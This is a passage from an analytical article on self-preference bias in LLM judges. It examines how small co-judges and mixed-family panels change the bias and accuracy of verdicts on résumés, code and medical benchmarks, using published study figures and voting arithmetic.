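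On LiveCodeBench, the smallest models were sometimes the most partial in their families. Pombal and colleagues report a ratio of wrong passes of 1.54 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, compared with 0.97 and 1.03 for the two larger models. For Qwen 3, the ratio fell from 2.21 at 4 billion parameters to 1.08 at 30 billion and 0.83 at 235 billion. The smallest Qwen judge's ratio stayed between 1.42 and 2.29 across five levels of judging difficulty, so difficulty probably does not explain its partiality.

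Part of the contrast comes from using a ratio. Gemma 4B wrongly passed 13.9% of its own failures and 9.0% of unrelated models' failures, whereas Gemma 27B wrongly passed about half of both. The smaller model was stricter with every candidate, including itself. But its accuracy was only 46%, because it also rejected most of the correct programs.

The pattern does not hold across tasks or developers. On IFEval, the largest Qwen model had the highest ratio in its family (1.30, against 1.06 for the smallest). On LiveCodeBench, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.15, against 5.97 for the smaller GPT-oss-120B.

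### How a co-judge treats the main judge's text

All these figures describe how models treat their own text, which is usually irrelevant to a co-judge's vote. Suppose GPT-4o screens résumés with a small Llama model as co-judge, and they must choose between a résumé that GPT-4o polished and one that a person wrote. The Llama model wrote neither, so its self-preference cannot affect the result, but a bias towards GPT-4o's résumé could.

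In the notation of the logistic model described earlier, let *M* be the main judge, *C* the co-judge and δ the lead in quality of *M*'s text over its rival. Then

P(*C* picks *M*'s text) = σ(δ + *b*(*C*, *M*))

where *b*(*C*, *M*) is the co-judge's bias towards the main judge's text. The co-judge's self-preference would be *b*(*C*, *C*), which does not appear in the formula. A co-judge with no self-preference at all but with *b*(*C*, *M*) = 0.5 would pick the main judge's text 62% of the time when the two texts were equally good.

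The exception is when the co-judge is also a candidate, as can happen on a leaderboard. Its self-preference then matters in every comparison that includes its own answer.

A judge with low self-preference can still be biased towards other models. Mahbub and Feng found that weaker models underestimated how often their own answers were better, and often preferred other models' reasoning even when their own answer was right. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five, overestimated its win rate as 73% when the correct figure was 66%. A small judge that overrates other models' explanations could side with the main judge in the cases where its vote should offset the main judge's bias.

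A similar concern arises when the rival text comes from a person. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o strongly preferred its own résumés to human-written ones but did not consistently prefer them to other models' résumés. This looks at least partly like a preference for machine-written text, which a co-judge of any size might share. The judges in Panickssery and colleagues' experiment also tended to score human summaries lower than model-written ones, including those by other models.

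Few studies report how each judge treats each other model's text. Pombal and colleagues do so for HealthBench. They calculate how far each judge's score for a candidate differs from a reference score, after removing the judge's general leniency or strictness. The reference is a majority vote of five large models, so the figures show departures from that vote rather than from the truth. Two candidates illustrate the problem, on a scale of 100 points:

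| Judge | Deviation for GPT-5's answers | Deviation for Llama 4 Scout's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.6 | +0.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −5.2 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −12.5 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −7.4 | +6.9 |

If a developer uses GPT-5 as the main judge, adds the two 4-billion-parameter models and averages the three scores, GPT-5's advantage of 4.6 points becomes a disadvantage of 5.1, a slightly larger error in the opposite direction. If Llama 4 Scout is the main judge instead, the same co-judges increase its advantage from 2.6 points to 3.7, even though neither wrote any of its answers.

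A likely reason is that the small judges often cannot tell good answers from bad ones. Such a judge gives all candidates similar scores, which underrates the best and overrates the worst. By the reference scores, GPT-5 was the best of the twelve candidates and Scout the worst. Small co-judges can therefore appear to correct a strong main judge's self-preference when they are underrating good answers, whichever model wrote them.

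A different risk is that a small judge from the main judge's family may favour the main judge's answers. Gemma 3 4B overrated the answers of Gemma 3 27B by 5.8 points on HealthBench. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed GPT-5's failures about nine times as often as it passed those of unrelated models, compared with 5.97 times as often for its own failures. A developer who checked only GPT-oss-120B's self-preference before using it as a co-judge would have underestimated how much it would favour GPT-5.

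## What happens when two small judges can outvote a large one?

When Xu and colleagues added their two small Llama co-judges to each of three large résumé screeners, the bias towards the large judge's own summaries fell by 60% to 71%. Simple arithmetic suggests that two co-judges guessing at random would have produced most of that fall, so the panel's effect on accuracy matters a good deal.

### The résumé experiment

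The experiment used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were in wide use. They came from LiveCareer, a résumé-building site, and covered 24 occupations. Xu and colleagues removed the short summary of the applicant that opened each résumé, gave the rest to a model and asked it to write a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The same model then compared its summary with the applicant's. It judged each pair once, with the two summaries in random order, and had to answer "A" or "B", with no option to declare a tie.

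Nine models took part, and the larger ones almost always chose their own work. GPT-4o did so in nearly 99% of pairs, a raw gap of 98 points. Some of that gap may have been deserved, because the applicants' summaries were very uneven. They ranged from three words to 1,216, whereas GPT-4o-mini's all had between 49 and 79. One applicant's summary opens with a wish to "Obtain a position working in customer service" and mentions no qualifications. An impartial reader could well prefer GPT-4o's summary for the same person, which lists a degree, two languages and four previous jobs.

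Xu and colleagues therefore estimated the equal-opportunity version of the bias, which compares texts of similar quality. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from authorship, from features of style such as sentence length and tone, and from automatic scores for how closely each summary matches the rest of the résumé. If β is the weight that the regression gives to authorship, then

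bias = σ(β) − σ(−β) = 2σ(β) − 1

where σ is the logistic function from earlier. For GPT-4o, β was 2.305. This means that it would pick its own summary 91% of the time when the measured features of the two summaries were the same, and the applicant's 9% of the time, which gives a bias of 82 points.

Word counts and overlap scores are only rough controls for quality. They do not measure whether a summary makes a good case for the applicant, so the 82 points may still include some deserved preference. Two further checks help a little. In the first, 18 people compared summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama each chose their own summary even where the people had preferred the applicant's, but each judge had only 30 labelled pairs.

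In the second check, the models polished the applicant's own summary and were told not to add or remove any claims. This removes most of the difference in content, and many applicants probably use a model this way. GPT-4o's bias fell from 82 points to 49, while Llama's fell from 79 to 69 and DeepSeek's from 72 to 64. Much of GPT-4o's original bias may therefore have come from what its summaries included, but all three judges still had a large bias.

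Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting. They gave a judge two summaries for each of five applicants, one written by the applicant and one by the judge's own model, and asked it to pick the best four of the ten. The model-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in sales and accounting. These simulations used single judges, so they do not show how a panel would change a shortlist.

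### What the panel and the prompt changed

The two co-judges were LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, which have one billion and three billion parameters. Xu and colleagues chose them because they showed little preference for their own summaries over the applicants', with scores of −1.4 points for the smaller model and 11.6 for the larger. A simple majority decided the panel's verdict.

The researchers also tried a cheaper remedy that needs no extra judge. They added an instruction to the main judge's prompt not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written the résumé, and to look only at the quality of the content. The biases, in percentage points, were:

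| Main judge | No remedy | Prompt instruction | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The panel reduced the bias by 63% for GPT-4o, 71% for Llama and 60% for DeepSeek. The instruction worked almost as well as the panel for Llama, with a reduction of 62%, but it reduced the bias by only 26% for GPT-4o and 17% for DeepSeek. Xu and colleagues do not report testing the two remedies together.

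Summaries of the study have overstated the prompt's effect. The Robert H. Smith School of Business at the University of Maryland, where Xu is a doctoral candidate, wrote in *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026) that the two strategies reduced the bias by more than half, but the study's table shows that the prompt did so for only one judge in three.

The estimates for the panel look fairly stable. An earlier version of the paper reported biases of 88, 84 and 78 points with no remedy and 32, 26 and 34 with the panel, so no panel figure moved by more than five points between versions. The prompt figure for GPT-4o rose by 13 points, from 48 to 61. The full study still seems to be unpublished. The version by Xu and colleagues in the proceedings of a 2025 conference is an extended abstract without the table, and the business school still called the study a working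 paper in June 2026.

A bias of 30 points is still large. It means the panel picks GPT-4o's summary 65% of the time and the applicant's 35% when the two are similar on the measured features. For an applicant who writes without help, 35% is a big improvement on 9%, but it is still less than an even chance.

### The arithmetic of a three-judge vote

Suppose the main judge picks its own text with probability *p*, and the two co-judges pick that text with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂. Suppose also that the three votes are independent, so that knowing one vote on a given pair does not help predict another.

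The main judge's text can win in two ways. Both co-judges may vote for it, which happens with probability *q*₁*q*₂, and then the main judge's vote makes no difference. Or the co-judges may split, and then the main judge decides. They split with probability *q*₁(1 − *q*₂) + *q*₂(1 − *q*₁), which simplifies to *q*₁ + *q*₂ − 2*q*₁*q*₂. Adding the two cases gives

P(panel picks the main judge's text) = *q*₁*q*₂ + *p*(*q*₁ + *q*₂ − 2*q*₁*q*₂)

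If two coin flips replace the co-judges, each picks the main judge's text half the time regardless of content, so *q*₁ = *q*₂ = 0.5 and the formula becomes 0.25 + 0.5*p*. With *p* = 0.91, as for GPT-4o, the panel picks GPT-4o's text 70.5% of the time and the other text 29.5% of the time. The bias is 41 points, half of the 82 points when GPT-4o judges alone. The bias halves for any *p*, because the main judge decides the outcome only when the coins disagree, which happens half the time.

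Two judges voting by coin flip would therefore have cut the bias to 41 points for GPT-4o, 40 for Llama and 36 for DeepSeek. The real panels cut it to 30, 23 and 29. GPT-4o's bias fell by 52 points, and coin flips alone would have produced 41 points of that drop.

The co-judges may have leaned slightly against GPT-4o's text, which could explain the remaining 11 points. If both picked it equally often, and independently, they must have picked it about 45% of the time to bring the panel's bias down to 30. The corresponding figures are 42% for Llama's text and 47% for DeepSeek's. These percentages are only illustrative, because the calculation treats every pair of summaries as alike, and Xu and colleagues report how the small models treated their own summaries but not how they voted on the main judges' summaries.

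The independence assumption also matters, because real judges' votes are not independent, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found for panels of up to nine models. Two co-judges with no lean would produce the same result if they agreed more often than two coin flips would. When neutral co-judges split on a share *s* of the pairs, the panel's bias is *s* times the main judge's bias. If they split on 37% of pairs instead of 50%, GPT-4o's bias of 82 points would become a panel bias of 30.

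Rearranging the formula gives the panel's bias directly. If *B* is the main judge's bias and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the co-judges' biases towards the main judge's text, measured in the same way and written as fractions, then

panel bias = ½(*B* + *d*₁ + *d*₂ − *B* × *d*₁ × *d*₂)

The last term is tiny when the co-judges are close to neutral, so the panel's bias is roughly half the sum of the three biases. Suppose the small models had favoured GPT-4o's summaries over the applicants' as much as they favoured their own, by −1.4 and 11.6 points. The panel's bias would then have been about 46 points, which is worse than with two coin flips in place of the small models. The actual bias was 30 points, so the small models must have voted differently on GPT-4o's summaries than on their own.

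### How close were the co-judges to coins?

There is some evidence that at least the smaller co-judge chose almost at random. The regression for each judge has a measure of fit (pseudo-*R*²) that is near 0 when the regression predicts the judge's choices no better than a coin toss, and near 1 when it predicts them almost perfectly. It was 0.915 for GPT-4o, 0.059 for the three-billion-parameter Llama and 0.005 for the one-billion-parameter Llama. Authorship, style and overlap with the résumé together were almost no help in predicting which summary the smallest model would choose.

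This does not prove that it chose at random, since it might have responded to some quality that the regression did not include. The figures also come from comparisons that involved its own summaries rather than GPT-4o's. But small judges' tendency to choose by position, described earlier, is a more ordinary explanation.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often judges fail to reverse their verdict when the two answers swap places. An earlier Llama with 8 billion parameters, which is larger than either co-judge, failed 76.2% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed 25.3% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges and found the strongest position bias among small and low-cost models. Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away from choosing each position equally often, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 points away. *When the Judge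 Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the less accurate of its eight judges also changed which answer they preferred more often when the order changed. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, did so for 32% of pairs, compared with 12% to 15% for the strongest models.

A judge that always picked the first summary would have looked neutral in the résumé experiment, because the random order put the model's own summary first about half the time.

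Position bias could also account for the extra fall below 41 points. Two co-judges that both tend to pick the first summary will agree more often than two coin flips, so the main judge will cast the deciding vote less often. If both always picked the first summary, they would never split, and the panel's self-preference would disappear, but its verdict would depend only on the order of the summaries. Judging every pair in both orders would reveal this.

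### The largest fall came from a single family

Both co-judges came from Meta's Llama line, so the panel led by LLaMA-3.3-70B contained three models from one family. Its bias fell by 71%, more than for either of the panels that mixed two families. Xu and colleagues credit the diversity of the models on the panel, and the business school's summary calls the voting remedy "model diversity", but the results do not support this explanation if diversity means different families.

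Family preference would predict the opposite, because small Llamas that favoured text by a larger Llama should have been less useful against its bias than against GPT-4o's. In the illustration with independent votes, they picked the larger Llama's summaries 42% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-4o's and 47% for DeepSeek's. The differences between the panels are small, and the table gives no confidence intervals, so the ranking of the three could easily change in a second experiment. The result does establish that a panel can more than halve this kind of bias even when all its judges come from the same family.

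One reason may be that the large judges' bias was partly the general preference for machine-written text mentioned earlier. After the quality controls, DeepSeek favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's over its own by 18 points. Co-judges too weak to have a firm preference could dilute this general bias whatever family they came from. Xu and colleagues did not report panel results for pairs in which both summaries came from models, where a judge's preference for its own family would matter more.

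### The effect on accuracy

Xu and colleagues report the panel's bias but not its accuracy, which their design would have made hard to measure. Both summaries in a pair describe the same person, so there is no better applicant to find, whereas an employer uses the judge to choose between different people. Humans had also labelled the better summary in only 30 pairs per comparison.

The three-judge formula also gives the panel's accuracy if *p*, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are each judge's probability of picking the better text. If the main judge is right 85% of the time and the two co-judges choose at random, the panel is right 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 67.5% of the time. This halves the main judge's advantage over guessing, from 35 percentage points to 17.5, just as random co-judges halve its bias. If the co-judges are independent and each right 80% of the time, the panel is right 0.64 + 0.85 × 0.32 = 91.2%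 of the time, so weaker co-judges can still improve the verdict.

A bias test cannot tell these two panels apart. When two texts are equally good, an able and neutral co-judge has no reason to prefer either, and it picks each half the time, exactly as a coin would. The difference shows only when one text is better. The table below assumes independent votes and a main judge with GPT-4o's bias that is right 85% of the time on texts by other writers:

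| Added to the main judge | Bias on equally good texts | Accuracy when one text is better |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82 points | 85% |
| Two coins | 41 points | 67.5% |
| Two neutral co-judges, each right 80% of the time | 41 points | 91% |

A company that measured only the bias would see the same improvement in both cases, but with the coins it would reject the better applicant in about a third of its comparisons, up from 15%.

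How good do the co-judges have to be? The panel's verdict differs from the main judge's only when both co-judges oppose it. This helps when the main judge is wrong and both co-judges are right, and it hurts when the main judge is right and both co-judges are wrong. The panel is therefore more accurate than the main judge alone if

*q*₁*q*₂(1 − *p*) > *p*(1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)

If the main judge is right 85% of the time, two co-judges of equal accuracy must each be right more than about 70% of the time for the panel to outperform the main judge alone. If the main judge is right 95% of the time, that threshold rises to 81%. A better main judge therefore needs better co-judges, and co-judges that improved accuracy with last year's main judge could easily reduce it with that judge's successor.

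The two small Llamas can fall above or below this line, depending on how they are used. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well both could judge whether answers to questions from eight datasets were correct. When they had to reply within 10 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the one-billion-parameter model was right 43% of the time and the three-billion-parameter model 80%. With up to 8,192 tokens, enough to reason before giving a verdict, they reached 66% and 82%.

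If they joined a main judge that is right 85% of the time, again with independent votes, the panel would be right about 80% of the time with the short replies and 88% with the long ones. The judges in the résumé experiment had to reply with a single letter, which is closer to the short replies. Checking answers is a different task from comparing résumés, so these figures don't estimate what happened in the experiment. But they show that the same two co-judges could make a panel worse or better than its main judge, and that the smallest model would probably be the weak point.

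### The decisive vote

When the two small judges agree, they outvote the large one, so its bias can affect the outcome only when they disagree. How often they disagree depends largely on how close the two texts are in quality.

Suppose the main judge always votes for its own text, even though the rival's is better, and the co-judges are neutral and independent:

| How often each co-judge picks the better text | How often the co-judges split | How often the main judge's text wins |
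|---|---|---|
| 50% (no difference they can detect) | 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 42% | 51% |
| 90% | 18% | 19% |
| 99% | 2% | 2% |

When the rival's text is obviously better, the co-judges nearly always agree on it and outvote the main judge. When it is only slightly better, the co-judges often split, and the main judge's own text can still win half the time or more. A panel of able judges is therefore good at stopping a clearly inferior summary from winning because the main judge wrote it, but it protects much less against favouritism in close calls.

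Many of the decisions that matter are close calls, such as choosing who gets the last interview place or ranking the top entries on a leaderboard, which are often about equally good. The mix of close and clear cases also affects how much bias a panel is found to remove. The same panel will remove nearly all of the bias when most test pairs have an obvious winner, and about half when the texts are equally good. Two studies of the same three judges could therefore report very different reductions without either having made a mistake.

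Ties make the problem worse under some pooling rules. The résumé judges had to choose, but many evaluations let a judge declare a tie. Suppose two texts are equally good and both co-judges correctly call a tie, while the main judge votes for its own text. If the text with the most votes wins, the main judge's text wins by one vote to none, and the panel has not reduced the bias. Two co-judges voting at random would reduce it on these pairs, because they would outvote the main judge about a quarter of the time. One fix is to require at least two votes for a win and to record a tie otherwise. The main judge then cannot decide a comparison alone, although the panel will leave more pairs undecided.

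### Five judges

On a panel of five, the main judge is decisive only when the four co-judges split two against two. If each picks the main judge's text with probability *q*, independently of the others, this happens with probability

6*q*²(1 − *q*)²

The 6 is the number of ways to choose which two of the four vote for the main judge's text. With four coins, the probability is 37.5%, so GPT-4o's bias would fall from 82 points to 31, compared with 41 for two coins. But accuracy would also fall further, from 85% to 63%. Four independent co-judges that are each right 80% of the time would also reduce the bias to 31 points on equally good texts, while raising accuracy to 95%.

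The first two co-judges reduce the bias by 41 points, and the next two by only another 10. As more neutral co-judges are added, the main judge's influence on equally good texts falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of co-judges, so it would take about 64 of them to reduce the bias to a tenth of its original size. That would probably cost more than finding a less biased main judge. Adding co-judges helps more on pairs with a clear winner, because able co-judges seldom split evenly. Four co-judges that are each right 80% of the time split evenly on 15% of pairs, whereas two split on 32%.

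A larger panel also needs enough good judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared twelve LLM judges with human preferences in several languages, using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to each possible verdict, including ties. The best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 49.4. A majority vote of the top five scored 48.9, and the score fell to 46.5 with nine judges and 45.7 with all twelve. A developer who kept adding judges to dilute Gemini's bias would have moved further from the human verdicts each time.

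## What have panels from several model families achieved?

In 2024, Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere ran the first full test of a mixed panel with no main judge. Their panel consisted of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, all fairly small and cheap. They compared it with GPT-4, then the usual judge.

### Agreement with people

Much of the test used factual questions. A candidate model looked up evidence and wrote an answer, and each judge compared that answer with a human-written reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect. Cohere's annotators did the same without knowing which model had written the answer.

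Verga and colleagues combined these verdicts by "max voting", which appears to mean that the verdict with the most votes wins, not that an answer passes if any one judge approves it. With three judges and two possible verdicts, this is an ordinary majority vote. In another experiment the judges used a five-point scale, and the researchers took the mean score because three judges often produced no clear majority.

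They measured agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the judge and the annotator agree, and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If both mark 80% of answers correct, they will agree on 68% by chance alone, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.69. The results on three sets of questions were:

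| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| **Panel** | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people more than GPT-4 did on all three sets. Its lead over its best member was much smaller, at 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA. On HotpotQA, Haiku alone did slightly better. Averaged over the three sets, Haiku scored 0.839 and the panel 0.845. The table has no confidence intervals, and differences this small could easily be noise.

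The panel's main advantage was that developers didn't have to know in advance which judge to pick. A developer who chose Command R based on the TriviaQA results would have had the worst judge in the table for HotpotQA.

The Natural Questions result also makes the panel look better than it should, because a good part of its lead over GPT-4 came from a prompt that suited the smaller models better. GPT-4 agreed with people less (kappa 0.627) than a simple program that checks whether the reference answer appears in the text (0.651). Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge instead of comparing the two answers. When they told it not to overthink, its kappa rose to 0.725, which closed about 70% of the gap to the panel. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse.

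The five-point scale came from a harder test, Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected from Chatbot Arena in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. A judge such as GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro compares each candidate's answer with one from an older GPT-4, in both orders. Li and colleagues also tried an ensemble of two judges, an early and minimal mixed panel. A panel of two can't outvote a biased judge, but averaging the scores halves the effect of that judge's favouritism if the other judge is neutral.

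Verga and colleagues ranked the candidates by the panel's mean scores and compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, which is based on human votes. The panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with the leaderboard, compared with 0.883 for Haiku or GPT-3.5 alone and 0.817 for GPT-4. On Kendall's tau, which measures how many pairs of models are in the right order, the panel scored 0.778, Haiku 0.722 and GPT-4 0.667. These values fit a ranking of nine models, or 36 pairs, of which the panel would have put four in the wrong order, Haiku five and GPT-4 six. The result is encouraging, but the panel would have ordered only one more pair correctly than Haiku did.

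A later experiment found something similar with newer judges. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) built a system in which language models write test questions, answer them and judge one another's answers. In one check, they compared the judges' scores for 900 answers to coding and summarisation tasks with automatic measures of similarity to a reference text, which are a crude guide to quality. The correlations were low for all four judges, from −0.04 for GPT-3.5 to 0.31 for Claude Haiku. The mean of the four judges' scores had a correlation of 0.24, well above the worst judge but clearly below the best.

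On science questions with exact answers, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave identical verdicts, so the panel's verdicts had the same correlation with the truth (0.86) as each member's.

In these tests, a mixed panel usually did about as well as a good member alone and avoided the risk of choosing a bad judge. That benefit mostly disappears when a developer already has human labels for the task and can see which judge is best.

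### How evenly the panel treated candidates

A judge can agree with people fairly often overall while still favouring particular candidates. Verga and colleagues therefore calculated, for each candidate, the accuracy that a judge gave it minus the accuracy that the annotators gave it. Overrating every candidate by five points doesn't change their ranking, but overrating some more than others can distort it and increases the standard deviation of these differences.

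On questions that required several rounds of searching, the panel's standard deviation was 2.2 points, the lowest of any judge. GPT-3.5 had the highest, at 6.1. On one of the two datasets, each model that was both judge and candidate scored itself more generously than any other judge did, as we would expect from self-preference.

Part of this narrowing would happen with almost any panel. If three judges each have a standard deviation of 6.1 points and make unrelated errors, the mean of their scores has a standard deviation of about 3.5 (6.1 ÷ √3), no matter who developed them. Judges from one family might make more similar errors, so averaging their scores would help less, but the experiment didn't include a single-family panel. The standard deviation also reflects every kind of uneven error, so 2.2 is not an estimate of how much self-preference remained.

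The panel of three small models was seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo, depending on the mix of input and output. In 2024 the three models together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30. The saving came from using small models. Pooling only adds calls, so Haiku alone would have cost less than the panel.

### Self-preference on tasks that a program can check

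Verga and colleagues did not test mathematics or reasoning, where judges often struggle. The rubric study by Pombal and colleagues covers some of this, using more recent models and tasks with a definite right answer. Its twelve judges, all of which were also candidates, came from five families: three Gemma 3 models, two Llama 4 models, three Qwen 3 models, GPT-5 and its open-weight relative GPT-oss-120B, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

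The panel consisted of the largest model from each family, and a majority of the five decided each criterion. Pombal and colleagues then took each member's own output and compared the member's ratio of wrong passes when it judged alone with the panel's ratio on the same output. A ratio of 1 is neutral, and higher values mean leniency towards that member's work:

| Panel member | LiveCodeBench: alone | LiveCodeBench: panel | IFEval: alone | IFEval: panel |
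|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On LiveCodeBench, the programming benchmark, the ratio fell significantly for every member except Qwen. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, most ratios fell a little, but none of the five changes was statistically significant. IFEval had less bias to remove. It also provided less data for detecting a change, because each member had failed only 32 to 99 criteria.

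A fall in the ratio is an improvement only if it brings the ratio closer to 1, and not all four significant falls did. The panel brought the ratios for GPT-5, Claude and Qwen closer to 1, but moved Llama's further away. Gemma's own ratio was already neutral at 1.03, and the panel made it worse, being less than half as likely to wrongly pass Gemma's failures as those of unrelated models.

A likely reason is that weaker programmers make more obvious mistakes. Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs by how accurately the twelve judges assessed them. The hardest programs, on which judges were right less than 70% of the time, accounted for 69% of Claude's failed tests and 65% of GPT-5's, but only 44% of Qwen's, 36% of Llama's and 32% of Gemma's. The panel's ratios follow nearly the same order as these percentages. The comparison is partly circular, because the panel's members helped determine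 which programs counted as hard. Difficulty measured this way also does not explain why the panel's ratio was 4.18 for GPT-5 and only 1.29 for Claude.

The large fall for GPT-5 may come partly from the panel wrongly passing more of other models' failed work. GPT-5 alone wrongly passed only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, but some other judges on the panel wrongly passed far more: Llama 58%, Gemma 51%, Claude 17% and Qwen 8%.

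If the five judges voted independently at these average rates, a majority would wrongly pass about 8% of unrelated models' failures, roughly four times GPT-5's own rate. A ratio of 4.18 would then mean that the panel wrongly passed about 34% of GPT-5's failures, compared with 38% for GPT-5 alone. On this rough calculation, nearly all of the fall from 20.15 to 4.18 comes from the panel making more mistakes about other models' programs. Judges' errors overlap in practice, so the panel's true error rate on those programs is probably higher than 8%. In that case, the panel may have passed as many of GPT-5's failures as GPT-5 did.

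A developer who replaced GPT-5 with this panel would probably get a judge that treats candidates more evenly but is worse at finding bugs. That could be a reasonable trade for a leaderboard, but it would be a bad one for deciding whether a program is safe to release.

### Mistakes that the judges share

A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the panel makes. To look for such mistakes, Pombal and colleagues selected criteria that all twelve candidates had failed and measured agreement among the five panel members. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

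The correct verdict on all of these items is "not met", so alpha, which measures agreement above chance, can be positive only if the judges tend to wrongly pass the same items. On LiveCodeBench, alpha was 0.154 for these items and 0.353 for all items. On IFEval it was 0.308 for these items, but there were only 60 of them, from five criteria across twelve candidates.

Pombal and colleagues conclude that these shared mistakes explain part of the self-preference that remains after the vote. That seems right for a model such as GPT-5, whose failures are hard to spot. When other judges miss the same bug, they vote with GPT-5 for its faulty program even though they have no bias toward it. The figures do not show how large this part is, because alpha measures agreement over all candidates together, not over each member's own work.

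Pombal and colleagues found that removing the criteria on which judges disagreed most was an effective way to reduce self-preference. A developer could therefore use a panel to find badly worded or ambiguous criteria and drop or rewrite them. But some criteria probably cause disagreement because they are difficult, and dropping those would make the benchmark worse at separating the strongest models.

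### When the panel sets the standard

On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, the reference was the majority vote of the same five large models that made up this panel. A judge's verdict counted as a wrong pass only when that majority had failed the answer. This method understates the bias of the panel's own members.

If GPT-5 wrongly judges that its own answer meets a criterion, and the other four judges split evenly, GPT-5's vote decides the majority and the reference records the criterion as met. GPT-5's error is then treated as correct, so it isn't counted as self-preference.

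To estimate the size of the effect, Pombal and colleagues rebuilt the reference for each judge without any member of that judge's family. GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67. GPT-oss-120B was not on the panel, but its ratio rose from a neutral 1.00 to 1.26 when GPT-5, which belongs to the same family, was left out of the reference. The other ten judges' ratios changed by 0.02 or less. Leaving out a judge's family takes little extra work when the verdicts already exist, but it doesn't remove biases that the remaining families share.

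A majority reference also makes Qwen 3 235B look better than it may be. Its scores for the twelve candidates, adjusted for its general leniency, never differed from the reference by more than 0.7 points out of 100. But Qwen was the middle member in leniency, so its closeness to the majority may not mean it was the fairest judge. Measured against the reference, Gemma wrongly passed 34% of unrelated models' failures, Llama 24%, Qwen 9%, GPT-5 5% and Claude 3%.

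If the lenient judges pass nearly everything that the strict ones pass, the middle judge's vote will almost always match the majority. Qwen may therefore be close to the reference because it is the middle judge in strictness, rather than because it is fair. This closeness also means that Qwen alone would have produced nearly the same scores as all five judges, with a fifth of the calls.

### Is it the mix of families that helps?

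Pombal and colleagues tried to find out which features of a panel go with less self-preference. They listed all 2,497 panels of two to six judges that can be made from their twelve, and fitted a regression on the number of judges, the number of families and the members' average accuracy. The outcome was the average of the members' individual ratios. A positive coefficient therefore means *more* self-preference:

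| Change in the panel | Effect on the average ratio, IFEval | Effect on the average ratio, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One more judge | −0.007 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| One more family | +0.014 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Average accuracy 10 points higher | +0.23 | +1.76 |

On IFEval, panels with more families had slightly more biased members, which the appendix describes as a "small positive association" between family diversity and self-preference. Panels of more accurate judges also had higher average self-preference ratios, and this association was much stronger.

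GPT-5 probably accounts for much of the accuracy effect on LiveCodeBench, since it has high accuracy and an extreme ratio and appears in 1,023 of the 2,497 panels. But accuracy and the ratio also rose together within a single model. When Pombal and colleagues had Claude Sonnet reason before judging on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92% and its ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6.

The regression can't show whether mixing families works, because its outcome is the average of the bias ratios that members show when judging alone, not the bias of the panel's vote. Even if the members' biases cancelled perfectly in a vote, that average would be the same. The 2,497 panels are also combinations of the same twelve judges, so they provide much less information than 2,497 independent panels would, and the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

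Apartsin and Aperstein's CoEval requires judges from different vendors, and it can also exclude any judge from the same vendor as the candidate. With this exclusion, no model can influence the score of its own family, however biased it is. Voting alone cannot guarantee this, but the exclusion does not prevent a judge from favouring another vendor's style.

The evidence for the rule is weaker. In three case studies, on drug interactions, clinical reasoning and legal analysis, GPT-4o-mini was both a judge and a candidate. Apartsin and Aperstein measured how much more it favoured itself over a rival than judges from other vendors favoured it over that rival. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was +0.04 for clinical reasoning and −0.04 for each of the other two. They took this as a sign that vendor diversity had already neutralised the bias.

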